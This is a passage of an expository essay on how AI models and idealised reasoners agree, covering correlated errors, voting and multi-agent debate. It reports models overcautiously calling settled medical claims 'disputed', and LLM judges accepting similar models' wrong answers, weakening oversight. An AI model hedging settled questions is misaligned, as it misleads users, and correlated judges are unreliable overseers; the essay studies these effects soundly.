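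Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied how much agents have to communicate. Suppose N agents must come within ε of one another on each of M questions. Nayebi proved that in some cases, whatever method they use, they must exchange a number of bits of the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of questions doubles the minimum communication needed for agreement, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Intelligence can't reduce this minimum, because it applies even to perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power.

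For most disputes, though, the minimum is small. If 100 agents must come within ten percentage points of one another on ten questions, the formula gives about 330,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is around 40 kilobytes, much less than a typical photograph. The minimum becomes impractically large only when the number of questions is enormous. Nayebi mainly addresses attempts to make AI systems share all human values, which could involve a separate question for every possible situation, and recommends choosing a short list of values instead.

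Nayebi's results for agents with limited computing power look much worse. Even for two such agents with a common prior, one question and very loose standards of agreement, the upper limit on the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this limit is for one procedure, which makes the agents hard to distinguish from perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that agreement must take anywhere near that long. Nayebi does prove that procedures of this type can take exponentially long when the agents disagree about something very rare.

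Nayebi's agents can also start with different priors. They exchange messages and learn from them until a single prior could account for all their opinions, and then continue as if they had always shared it. This seems unlikely to help two advisers who have already pooled all their records and still disagree, since they would have nothing left to tell each other.

### Agreement between imperfect reasoners

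Reasoners who don't try to be perfect Bayesians can avoid much of this difficulty. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor and a predictive model that see different information about each patient and take turns stating a probability of disease. They require only that each party's probabilities be calibrated given what the other has just said. For example, among all the cases in which the model said 70% just after the doctor said 40%, 70% of the patients should have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

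Calibration makes long disagreements rare. In cases where the doctor says 40% and the model then estimates 70%, the disease is present 70% of the time, so the doctor's figure was 30 points too low on average. Moving from 40% to 70% reduces the average squared error by 0.3², or 0.09. Every new estimate that differs from the previous one by at least ε reduces this error by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, which limits the number of such estimates.

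The resulting limit is 1/(ε²δ) messages, the same as Aaronson's, where δ is now the share of cases in which the parties may fail to agree. If they name the treatment they prefer instead of stating a probability, they agree when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, and the limit falls to 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 messages instead of 1,000.

The parties don't need a common prior. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that meets the requirement, so developers could supply this condition. The final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, so the parties do more than compromise.

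However, the guarantee covers a long series of cases in which the parties learn the right answer after each one. A hospital can provide such a series. The flood advisers get one result a year, and the forecasters who disagreed about AI and human extinction may have to wait until 2100 for theirs. If the dispute is over how much future residents count, there will never be a result. The guarantee also requires the doctor to be calibrated, and running an algorithm on the model can't correct the doctor's statements.

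### Knowing that the other side is rational

Even perfectly rational people with a common prior can still disagree if they aren't sure of each other's rationality. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof assumes common knowledge that both people update by Bayes' rule, and common knowledge of which prior they share. The usual arguments for a common prior support neither assumption.

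One of Lederman's examples has six equally likely states, and Arnheim and Diotima each estimate the probability that the true state is either 1 or 6. Arnheim can tell only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and gives a probability of 1/3 either way. Diotima can tell whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. The true state is 1, so she knows it is in {1,2} and gives a probability of 1/2.

If the state had been 3, 4, 5 or 6, a rational Diotima would have said 1/4, and Arnheim could have learned something from her answer. But this Diotima would have given too much weight to state 6 and said 1/2 as before. Her answer is therefore the same in every state, and so is Arnheim's. Neither can learn from the other, and they will go on saying 1/2 and 1/3 forever.

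In the actual state, both reason perfectly. Diotima would reason badly only in states that have not occurred, but Arnheim can't rule out one of them, state 3. He gives it a probability of one in three, which is a lot of doubt to have about someone's rationality. In another of Lederman's examples, two people have common knowledge that they are rational and share a prior, but not of which prior it is. Their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2.

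Lederman uses these examples to defend the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational opinion. Critics cite scientists who have disagreed for decades. Lederman replies that such scientists could be rational and share a prior without this being common knowledge among them. The same reply would help defend them against Cowen and Hanson's suspicion that someone in a lasting disagreement is irrational or dishonest.

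To agree, capable agents therefore have to be able to tell that the others are rational, as well as being rational themselves. That may get harder if more capable agents reason in ways that others can't follow. Copies of the same model might find it easier, because each could use its own reasoning as a guide to the others'.

Groups of current language models sometimes fail to agree even when the task is simple. Computer scientists have long known that a group can reach agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty or dishonest. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents can fail well within this limit. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them cared which number it was. Agreement was unreliable even when all the agents were honest, and it became less reliable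 as groups grew. Most failures happened because the group stalled or ran out of time.

### When a party gains by misreporting

Aumann's theorem can't be expected to help if the parties misstate their estimates. Suppose the taxpayers' adviser has private evidence that puts the flood danger at either 20% or 60%, and its client wants a low figure. But if the adviser always subtracts ten points, and everyone knows this, the other side can add them back. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, for a simple model in which an agent exaggerates its confidence or leans towards the previous speaker's view, that a listener can learn to correct the reports as long as different honest estimates still lead to different reports.

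But the adviser could say 20% whatever its evidence shows. A sensible opponent then has nothing to correct and will ignore the report. The two sides will still disagree, even if both are excellent reasoners and know exactly why. As Fearon argued about states, the temptation to lie comes from wanting a better deal, and intelligence doesn't remove that temptation.

Checking an adviser's forecasts against results can help. An adviser who keeps giving a 20% chance to events that happen 60% of the time will soon have a poor record, and a listener can adjust for it. This works less well if the adviser is honest in routine cases and lies only in the rare ones that matter most.

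### Agreement that carries no information

Agents can meet all the theorem's conditions and still not reach a useful answer, as in the example of the two sluice gates. The same thing happens if two agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 50% and agree at once, although either could give the other the answer by saying how its coin landed.

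The agents in this example share a prior, reason perfectly, tell the truth and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. More intelligence could not improve their estimates, although it might lead them to talk about the coins instead.

A small change to the problem makes the estimates informative. In a simple case of the model that Shi and colleagues use, Alice and Bob each see a coin and want to predict an event whose probability starts at 50%. The probability goes up 20 points if Alice's coin is heads and down 20 if it is tails. It then goes up 15 points if the coins match and down 15 if they don't.

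Suppose Alice sees heads. She says 70%, so Bob knows what her coin shows. If his coin is also heads, he says 85%, and if it is tails, he says 55%. Either way, they have now pooled everything they know. In the original example, Alice's coin on its own did not change her estimate, so Bob could not work out from her estimate what the coin showed.

Now suppose Alice and Bob can say only whether the event is more likely than not. Alice says yes. Bob also says yes, whether his estimate is 85% or 55%, so Alice never learns what his coin shows. Shi and colleagues extend the example by giving Alice another coin, which can move the probability by a further 10 points. Alice and Bob then agree throughout the yes-or-no conversation, but a quarter of the time they end with the wrong choice, meaning they would have chosen differently if they had pooled their evidence.

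Agreement can also mean little because the agents have too much in common. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the decisions of AI agents easier to audit, describes the use of Aumann's theorem for debates between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". It gives a standard approximation for how many independent opinions a group of n agents is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

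n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, five agents provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of agents can provide more than two independent ones would. Copies of one model come closest to having a common prior, but for the same reason their agreement is likely to be weak evidence.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Some critics think Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models. Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that the theorem is about beliefs and that language models do not have any. A model produces text by sampling from a probability distribution over possible continuations. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are likely to come next, without having given rain a probability of 70%. It may also contradict itself when a user phrases the same question in two ways.

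Konigsberg adds that two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same information. If one recommends the flood barrier and the other opposes it, the difference comes from random sampling. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement. He attributes disagreement between different models to differences in how developers built them, and he does not count those as evidence about the world either. On this view, an observer learns something about the models from their disagreement but nothing about the river, and should not treat their agreement as confirmation.

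Konigsberg considers the objection that researchers have found patterns inside language models that track whether statements are true. He replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing it is cold, and that what a model writes may not match what it represents internally.

A model's answer can be evidence whether or not it has beliefs, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Suppose one model is right about 80% of questions of a certain kind, another is right about 70%, and their errors are independent. Someone who starts at 50% and learns that the first model answered yes should move to 80%. If the second model then answers no, they should drop to about 63%. That is still above 50%, so the two answers together are informative even though they conflict. Correlated errors would change these figures but would rarely make the answers worthless.

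Konigsberg's point about information also applies only to agents that have seen the same things. Agents often have private information, for example when each has read different files. Even a difference in training can be a difference in evidence. If one model learned from a century of river records and the other did not, they seem to differ in what information they have as well as in how their developers built them. A person's education also changes how they answer questions, and what they learned still seems to count as information.

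Calibration may also make it less important whether speakers believe what they say, because Collina and colleagues' results depend on how often statements turn out to be right. Shi and colleagues tested this with language models that each saw a different view of a maze and had to find a way through it. Agents that wrote down probabilities for the possible moves often did no better than agents that simply named a move, which supports Konigsberg's doubts about taking such numbers at face value. When Shi and colleagues corrected the probabilities to match how often the moves were right, the agents consistently did better.

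Konigsberg allows that systems with calibrated estimates of uncertainty may need separate treatment. His argument is strongest for single answers from copies of one model given the same prompt. Even there, many samples can be informative. If 70 of 100 answers recommend the barrier, developers can use that share as a rough estimate and check how often such estimates turn out to be right.

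## Do better AI models agree more, and are they right when they do?

A service such as Perplexity's Model Council treats agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Its models answer separately, so they can't pick up errors from one another through discussion, but they may still all make the same mistake.

Better models do agree more, partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each is right half the time, both are right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 8%, so they agree on a third of the questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on just over 81%. The accurate models agree more because they are right more often and each question has only one right answer, so they need not reason any more alike than the poor ones.

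Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, a study of early breast cancer, found that agreement was highest on questions with two options, but no higher than random choice would produce. Agreement was lowest on the most complex questions, where it differed most from chance.

To find out whether models are really alike, researchers can look only at the questions that both get wrong. With three wrong options, two unrelated models should choose the same one a third of the time. Alternatively, researchers can work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, and measure the excess:

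κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on about 65% of four-option questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A κ of zero would mean they agreed no more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

### Mistakes in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 exam-style questions, and pairs that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the figure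 was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' estimates for Helm imply that two models one standard deviation above average accuracy would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, where all the models were open and many were variants of one another, being one standard deviation more accurate added about five points, coming from the same company about seven, and sharing a basic design about eight.

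Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. They used a more refined version of κ, which includes the probability a model gives to each option as well as its top choice. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ but their probabilities are nearly identical, and the measure reflects that similarity.

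Part of this trend may come from the questions. A weak model gets many easy questions wrong by guessing, and two models' guesses seldom match. A strong model is wrong mostly where one wrong option is very tempting or the answer key is mistaken, and other strong models will tend to choose the same option. Both studies calculate chance agreement as if every wrong option were equally attractive, so their results can't show whether models are growing more alike or have only stopped guessing.

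The same pattern can appear where models make very few mistakes. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 96% and 98% of 233 exam questions correctly. The study's test results imply that Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be less than one question. Five questions are too few to prove much, but they hardly support the study's conclusion that the models' error patterns differ.

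Shared mistakes cause trouble when one model marks another's work, because the judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes failed to recognise. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.

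Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those rejected were presumably unsuitable, but applicants whom one model undervalued could not count on another employer's model to rate them higher.

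### What another opinion adds

The formula given earlier for the worth of n correlated opinions, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. It assumes that the errors are about the same size and that any two have correlation ρ. Averaging n independent estimates divides the mean squared error by n, but averaging n correlated ones divides it only by the formula's value, because the shared part of the error does not cancel. That value is therefore the number of independent estimates that would produce the same improvement.

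In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which already had answers. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

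At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones.

Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent people. Suppose three advisers estimate the damage from a flood, and each is typically wrong by 20 million euros. If their errors were independent, the average of their estimates would typically be wrong by 11.5 million. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average would typically be wrong by 18.4 million. Adding more advisers with the same correlation would never make the group worth more than 1.3 independent advisers.

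However, the models are probably less alike than 0.77 implies. Two forecasters who know nothing about the questions and each pick a number near 50% at random would both be about 50 points too low whenever the answer is yes and about 50 points too high whenever it is no. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, although they have no bias in common. Forecasters who answer the same questions and are often unsure will always look somewhat alike on this measure. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human figures come from a different study. Spiro did find that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is one clear sign of a shared bias.

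A similar problem could affect numerical estimates. Models that always guessed a million would be far too high on small quantities and far too low on large ones, so their errors would match. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026). They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but for a typical model this tendency explained only about 17% of the error shared by its answers to the same question. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed its effect, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

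They also tested teams of thirty copies of one model. A team's error was typically only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, and at best 5.4% smaller. If the copies had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, a team would have removed about three quarters of the error. The copies' answers did vary independently, but around the model's own wrong answer. For example, if a model's estimates of a river's flow center on ten times the true figure, averaging thirty of them still gives about ten times the true figure.

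Mixed teams drawn from five models of similar accuracy made errors 6.6% smaller than single-model teams did. But no mixture beat the most accurate model by itself.

Voting can also help less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while Gemini alone got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 voters were each right on three quarters of questions and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

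Someone who had to choose one of the 15 models blindly would do much better to take the majority vote. The average model scored only 74.6%, and only four models beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models together have far more knowledge than their vote shows. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if fifteen people each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

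### When the models are unanimous

Agreement between better models can be more reliable than agreement between weaker ones, yet add very little to a single model's answer. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally likely to be correct, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they share is right 94% of the time. If one model repeats 60% of the other's mistakes, a shared answer is right 86% of the time. If two better models are each right 95% of the time but repeat 90% of each other's mistakes, their shared answers are right 95.5% of the time. That is more often than the weaker models' shared answers, but only half a point better than asking one of the better models alone.

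Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg found an even weaker effect on medical claims. Their paper appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, an article on the popular-science site Naked Science, describes the results. The researchers collected 108 claims common on the Russian internet, about topics such as vaccines, vitamins and alternative medicine, and classified each as true, false or disputed with the help of medical specialists. Ten models then judged the claims repeatedly in Russian and English, under four sets of instructions, which produced about 90,000 verdicts.

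The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the 108 claims, and 31% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. A vote of three models was right on 67.6% of the claims, about the same as one reliable model. If that vote covered the same three models and all 108 claims, it was right on about 69% of the claims they agreed on and 61% of the rest. A user would then have learned hardly anything from unanimity about whether a verdict was right, although 18 split verdicts are too few for a precise comparison.

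Most of the mistakes came from calling a claim disputed when the specialists had judged it true or false. The models called nearly 60% of claims disputed, while the specialists put only 26% in that category. For example, the models called the false claim that rosehip tea raises blood sugar disputed because someone might add sugar or honey to the tea. When they answered true or false, they were right 87% to 96% of the time. The models' unanimous verdicts were wrong 28 times, and 26 of those errors were of this kind, according to the founder of a communications agency quoted in Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*.

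The models therefore seem to have shared a tendency toward caution much more than false medical beliefs. Shared caution is less dangerous than three models recommending the same harmful cure, but it can make a settled question look open. It also means some of the errors depend on where the specialists drew the line between false and disputed claims, and other doctors might have drawn it elsewhere.

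Models agreed much less often in a study of claims submitted to a fact-checking platform. Lenz Research had five leading models rate 997 of these claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models were not unanimous on 63% of the claims, and on 23% the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Unanimity is hard to reach with five models and five possible ratings, so this does not contradict the studies of shared mistakes. But it shows that a high rate of agreement on exam questions doesn't guarantee one on the claims people want checked.

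### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation. Spiro found some support for it by comparing the models' average errors with those of human forecasters in five subject areas. On questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models picked up biases people already had. But a correlation across only five subjects is weak evidence, and it disappeared in the smaller set of questions resolved after the release.

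Models also go through similar post-training, which may make both their factual answers and their preferences more alike. If developers reward answers that sound balanced, models from rival companies may all learn to call a claim disputed even when they know enough to settle it. The medical study fits this explanation better than it fits a lack of knowledge, because the models were usually right when they gave a definite verdict.

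Some models may have learned directly from others. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. The two companies had announced no connection between the models, but agreement this close is very hard to explain without one. For comparison, two Llama models, one apparently built from the other, agreed on 97%.

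The most hopeful explanation is that capable models converge because they are all learning about the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. A model represents each sentence or picture as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for things it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues argued that as models improve, they increasingly treat the same things as similar, even if one learned from text and another from pictures. They tested this with captioned photographs, comparing how language models grouped the captions with how vision models grouped the photographs. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the groups matched, but the best match was only about 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

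Two studies from 2025, cited by Kim and colleagues, found further similarities inside models. One showed that the internal representations of one model can be translated into those of another, and the other showed that different networks behave alike at similar depths. Kim and colleagues suggest that such similarities might explain the shared errors. But language models learn from much the same text, so the similarities could just as easily come from the text as from the world it describes. Huh and colleagues' comparison of text with pictures is a better test, although people chose and captioned the pictures.

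The hypothesis also explains shared correct answers better than shared mistakes. Two models that had both learned Colombian law would agree about it because they were right. If learning about the same reality were all that made models alike, their remaining mistakes should have little in common. Models that group ideas in the same way may also confuse the same ideas, but then their convergence would no longer be a reason to trust them.

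Some shared mistakes come from the test. Several of the Colombian questions that nearly every model got wrong referred to a document the models had not seen or a ruling too recent to be in their training data. One had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, but removing those questions hardly changed the result.

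*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) comes closer than the other studies to separating the models' similarities from the effect of the questions. Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement on each question from how often other models chose the same wrong answer, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They then looked for a predictor of the remaining agreement, using a measure based on file compression. Two texts have patterns in common if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately.

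Tieman and Markou applied this to 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts, after allowing for how often each character appeared. They compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models whose writing had the least structure in common shared about half as many mistakes, beyond those expected by chance, as pairs whose writing had the most. The link was fairly weak, but it held after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Patterns of wording contain no information about medicine or mathematics, so the link suggests that the similar writing and shared mistakes have a common origin in data, training or copying, though it does not show which.

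Experiments could narrow down the cause. To test the effect of training data, researchers could train two models of the same design from scratch on separate collections of text. If these models shared far fewer mistakes than two trained on the same collection, overlapping data would be a large part of the cause. This would be expensive with the largest models but practical with small ones. To test the effect of post-training, researchers could compare the same models before and after it. If the models habitually called claims disputed only after post-training, the training data could not be the whole explanation.

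Copying should produce a different pattern of errors. A developer could train a model to make some harmless and very unusual errors, then check whether later models from other companies made them and earlier ones did not. Shared training data would not produce that pattern unless the first model's answers had been posted online, which would also be a form of copying.

Testing whether models converge on the truth about the world requires questions on which most writing is wrong but direct measurement gives the right answer. If better language models increasingly agreed on these questions with models trained only on measurements, the best explanation would be that both were learning what the world is like. If the language models agreed only with one another and with the popular mistake, the cause would be the text they were trained on. For the same reason, a city that already has a language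 model's assessment of its river would probably learn more from a model trained on gauge readings than from a second language model, as long as the gauges work.

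## What happens when AI agents argue with each other

When models read one another's answers, they can correct each other's mistakes or copy them. Developers who let AI agents discuss a question hope the agents will correct each other, much as Mercier and Sperber hoped that people with different answers would check each other's arguments.

### How a group debate works

In a group debate, several agents first answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. In each later round, every agent receives the question again with its own last answer and the others' answers and reasoning, and all the agents write new answers at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, often two to five, the group's answer is the one that most agents give. In some versions each agent sees only a few of the others' answers, and in others a central agent reads all the answers and writes a combined one.

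Such groups often do better than a single agent, but so do groups that never talk. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%.

The group gains almost five points from voting alone, so comparing a debate with a single agent can't show that the discussion helped. To show that, an experiment has to compare the debate with a vote the agents took before the discussion.

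Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting in groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. On average, a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 72.1% of the time, a vote among five copies 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did the most harm in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents' vote was right on 99% of the questions before debate and 67% after three rounds. On some other sets, such as exam questions in professional medicine, Qwen's debates beat the vote by a percentage point or two.

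### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. Their model of an agent works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer a question, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then adds one ball for every answer it has seen in that round, including its own.

Suppose three agents each start with an urn holding three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, 1.8 of their three answers will be right. After the first round, each urn holds eight balls, of which an average of 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, still 60%, are for the right answer.

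The chance does change in any particular debate. If all three agents answer correctly, it rises to 75% for each of them, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 37.5%. But the possible gains and losses average out to zero. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The theorem shows that an agent's chance of being right is a martingale if that chance equals the average among the agents whose answers the agent sees, including itself. This condition holds for identical agents that all see one another's answers.

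Discussion can even make the vote slightly worse. In the example, the vote is right 64.8% of the time before discussion and 64.2% after one round. The agents are no more accurate individually, but they are more likely to be wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer mistakes.

The estimates of Aaronson's perfect reasoners are also martingales, but only from the reasoner's own point of view. An onlooker who knew the answer would expect good evidence to move the estimates towards it. In the urn model, even this onlooker would expect no improvement, because the agents respond only to how many others gave each answer and ignore their reasons. Using those counts alone, each agent could raise its chance of being right from 60% to 64.8% in one round by adopting the majority's first answer.

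Making the agents unequal does not alone change this result. Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's ability stays level on average, though individual agents may improve or get worse. Discussion improves the group only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues tested this by preventing agents from abandoning a right answer. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen's five-round debates from 71% to 83%, but the method isn't practical because it requires someone who already knows the answers. They also had agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. That raised the accuracy of two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, which is no better than voting without a debate.

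Real agents can read each other's arguments, and a sound argument may persuade them more than a flawed one. The theorem assumes that this doesn't happen, so whether debate helps depends on how agents respond to arguments.

### Debate compared with thinking alone

Debate also gives each agent more time to think, which could improve its answers even if it learned nothing from the others. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two effects. They gave 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety to groups of three agents, all copies of one model. In the debates, the agents read one another's answers over three rounds. In the control condition, each agent had the same number of rounds but saw only its own previous answer.

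The experiment used three small open models. The table gives the main results, in percentage points for the first two rows:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with thinking alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already fixed before writing, in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
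| Changed answers already fixed before writing, when thinking alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

The gains in accuracy were small, and Llama's gain could have been due to chance. Debate was clearly better than thinking alone only for Llama, because Llama became less accurate when it reconsidered its answers by itself. But with all three models, debate made the whole group more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

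After longer debates, the agents' opinions had very little independence left. Batra and colleagues had agents debate 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. Of the groups that began divided, 94% to 99% ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of those whose agents had thought alone. By the formula for correlated opinions, three agents that had debated such questions were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent ones, while three that had thought alone were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10. A user who sees three copies of a model agree after a long debate has therefore learned little more than they could have from one copy.

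Most debates ended with the answer that already had the most support. When a group began divided two to one and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the majority's first answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Most of the groups that agreed on a wrong answer had started with a majority for it.

### Answers chosen before the reasons

Batra and colleagues also tested whether the reasons an agent wrote caused it to change its answer. They took cases in which an agent had changed its answer after reading the others' messages, returned to the point just after it had read them, and forced it to answer before writing anything else. If this answer matched the one it eventually gave, the agent had made its choice before writing its reasons.

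As the last two rows of the table show, this was true of 48.5% to 65.4% of changed answers in debates, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when agents thought alone. Unrelated reasoning could still disrupt the early choice. With Qwen, inserting reasoning about a different question before the forced answer almost eliminated the gap between debate and thinking alone, while inserting meaningless filler made little difference.

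This is the closest direct test of whether AI agents' reasoning justifies choices they have already made, as Mercier and Sperber believe people's reasoning often does. It suggests that it often does, at least in small models. But in a third to a half of the debate cases, the answer was not yet fixed, so writing out the reasons may have influenced it. The comparison with thinking alone also exaggerates the effect. An agent that has read nothing new can change its answer only by thinking further or by chance, so one would expect few of its changes to be fixed in advance.

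A choice made while reading can still be a good one, since a person can be convinced by a good proof before writing anything about it. Batra and colleagues found some evidence that agents respond to arguments. They showed agents either another agent's bare answer or its reasoning with the final answer line removed. The reasoning had more influence, accounting for 69% of the combined effect with Qwen. However, such reasoning often makes the answer obvious, and the test did not show that good arguments had more influence than bad ones.

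Agents also gave more weight to arguments that appeared to be their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's previous response and another agent's response. This increased the agent's odds of choosing the answer labelled as its own over the other one by a factor of about 2 to 4, depending on the model. Trouche and colleagues' human participants made a similar mistake when they rejected their own arguments because they thought someone else had written them.

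The agents responded more reasonably to another agent's reputation. They gave more weight to an agent described as having a strong record on similar questions than to one with a poor record, and the record mattered more than the title "professor". An agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. Aumann's reasoners would also treat an opinion as evidence that depends on how reliable its source is. But the agents could not check the descriptions, so false ones would presumably have worked just as well.

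### When right answers are more persuasive

Other experiments suggest that discussion can bring agents closer to the truth. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents running one of four small models. The agents exchanged short messages for eight rounds about either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each message gave the sender's position and one reason for it. In many communities, the researchers told each agent that it tended to agree with some senders and disagree with others.

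The communities usually began with weak and mixed opinions, and these grew stronger as the agents talked. Some communities split into opposing camps, but consensus became more common with every round. El and colleagues fitted an equation to the agents' choices, similar to the one that described how agents agree on arbitrary labels. According to the equation, messages from friendly senders attracted agents much more strongly than messages from unfriendly senders repelled them. Two camps can last only if they repel each other enough, so this imbalance favours consensus.

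This result is consistent with Kahan's explanation of human polarisation. The agents had no friends or trust to lose by changing sides, even if some of them were playing strongly partisan people.

With all four models, majorities that were wrong at first on the mathematics problems switched to the right answer more often than right ones switched to the wrong answer. El and colleagues compared each community's final majority with its first one, so voting alone can't explain this. Their estimates imply that a friendly sender with the right answer had 11% to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer. The urn model leaves out this advantage, and even a small one can add up when many agents exchange messages over eight rounds.

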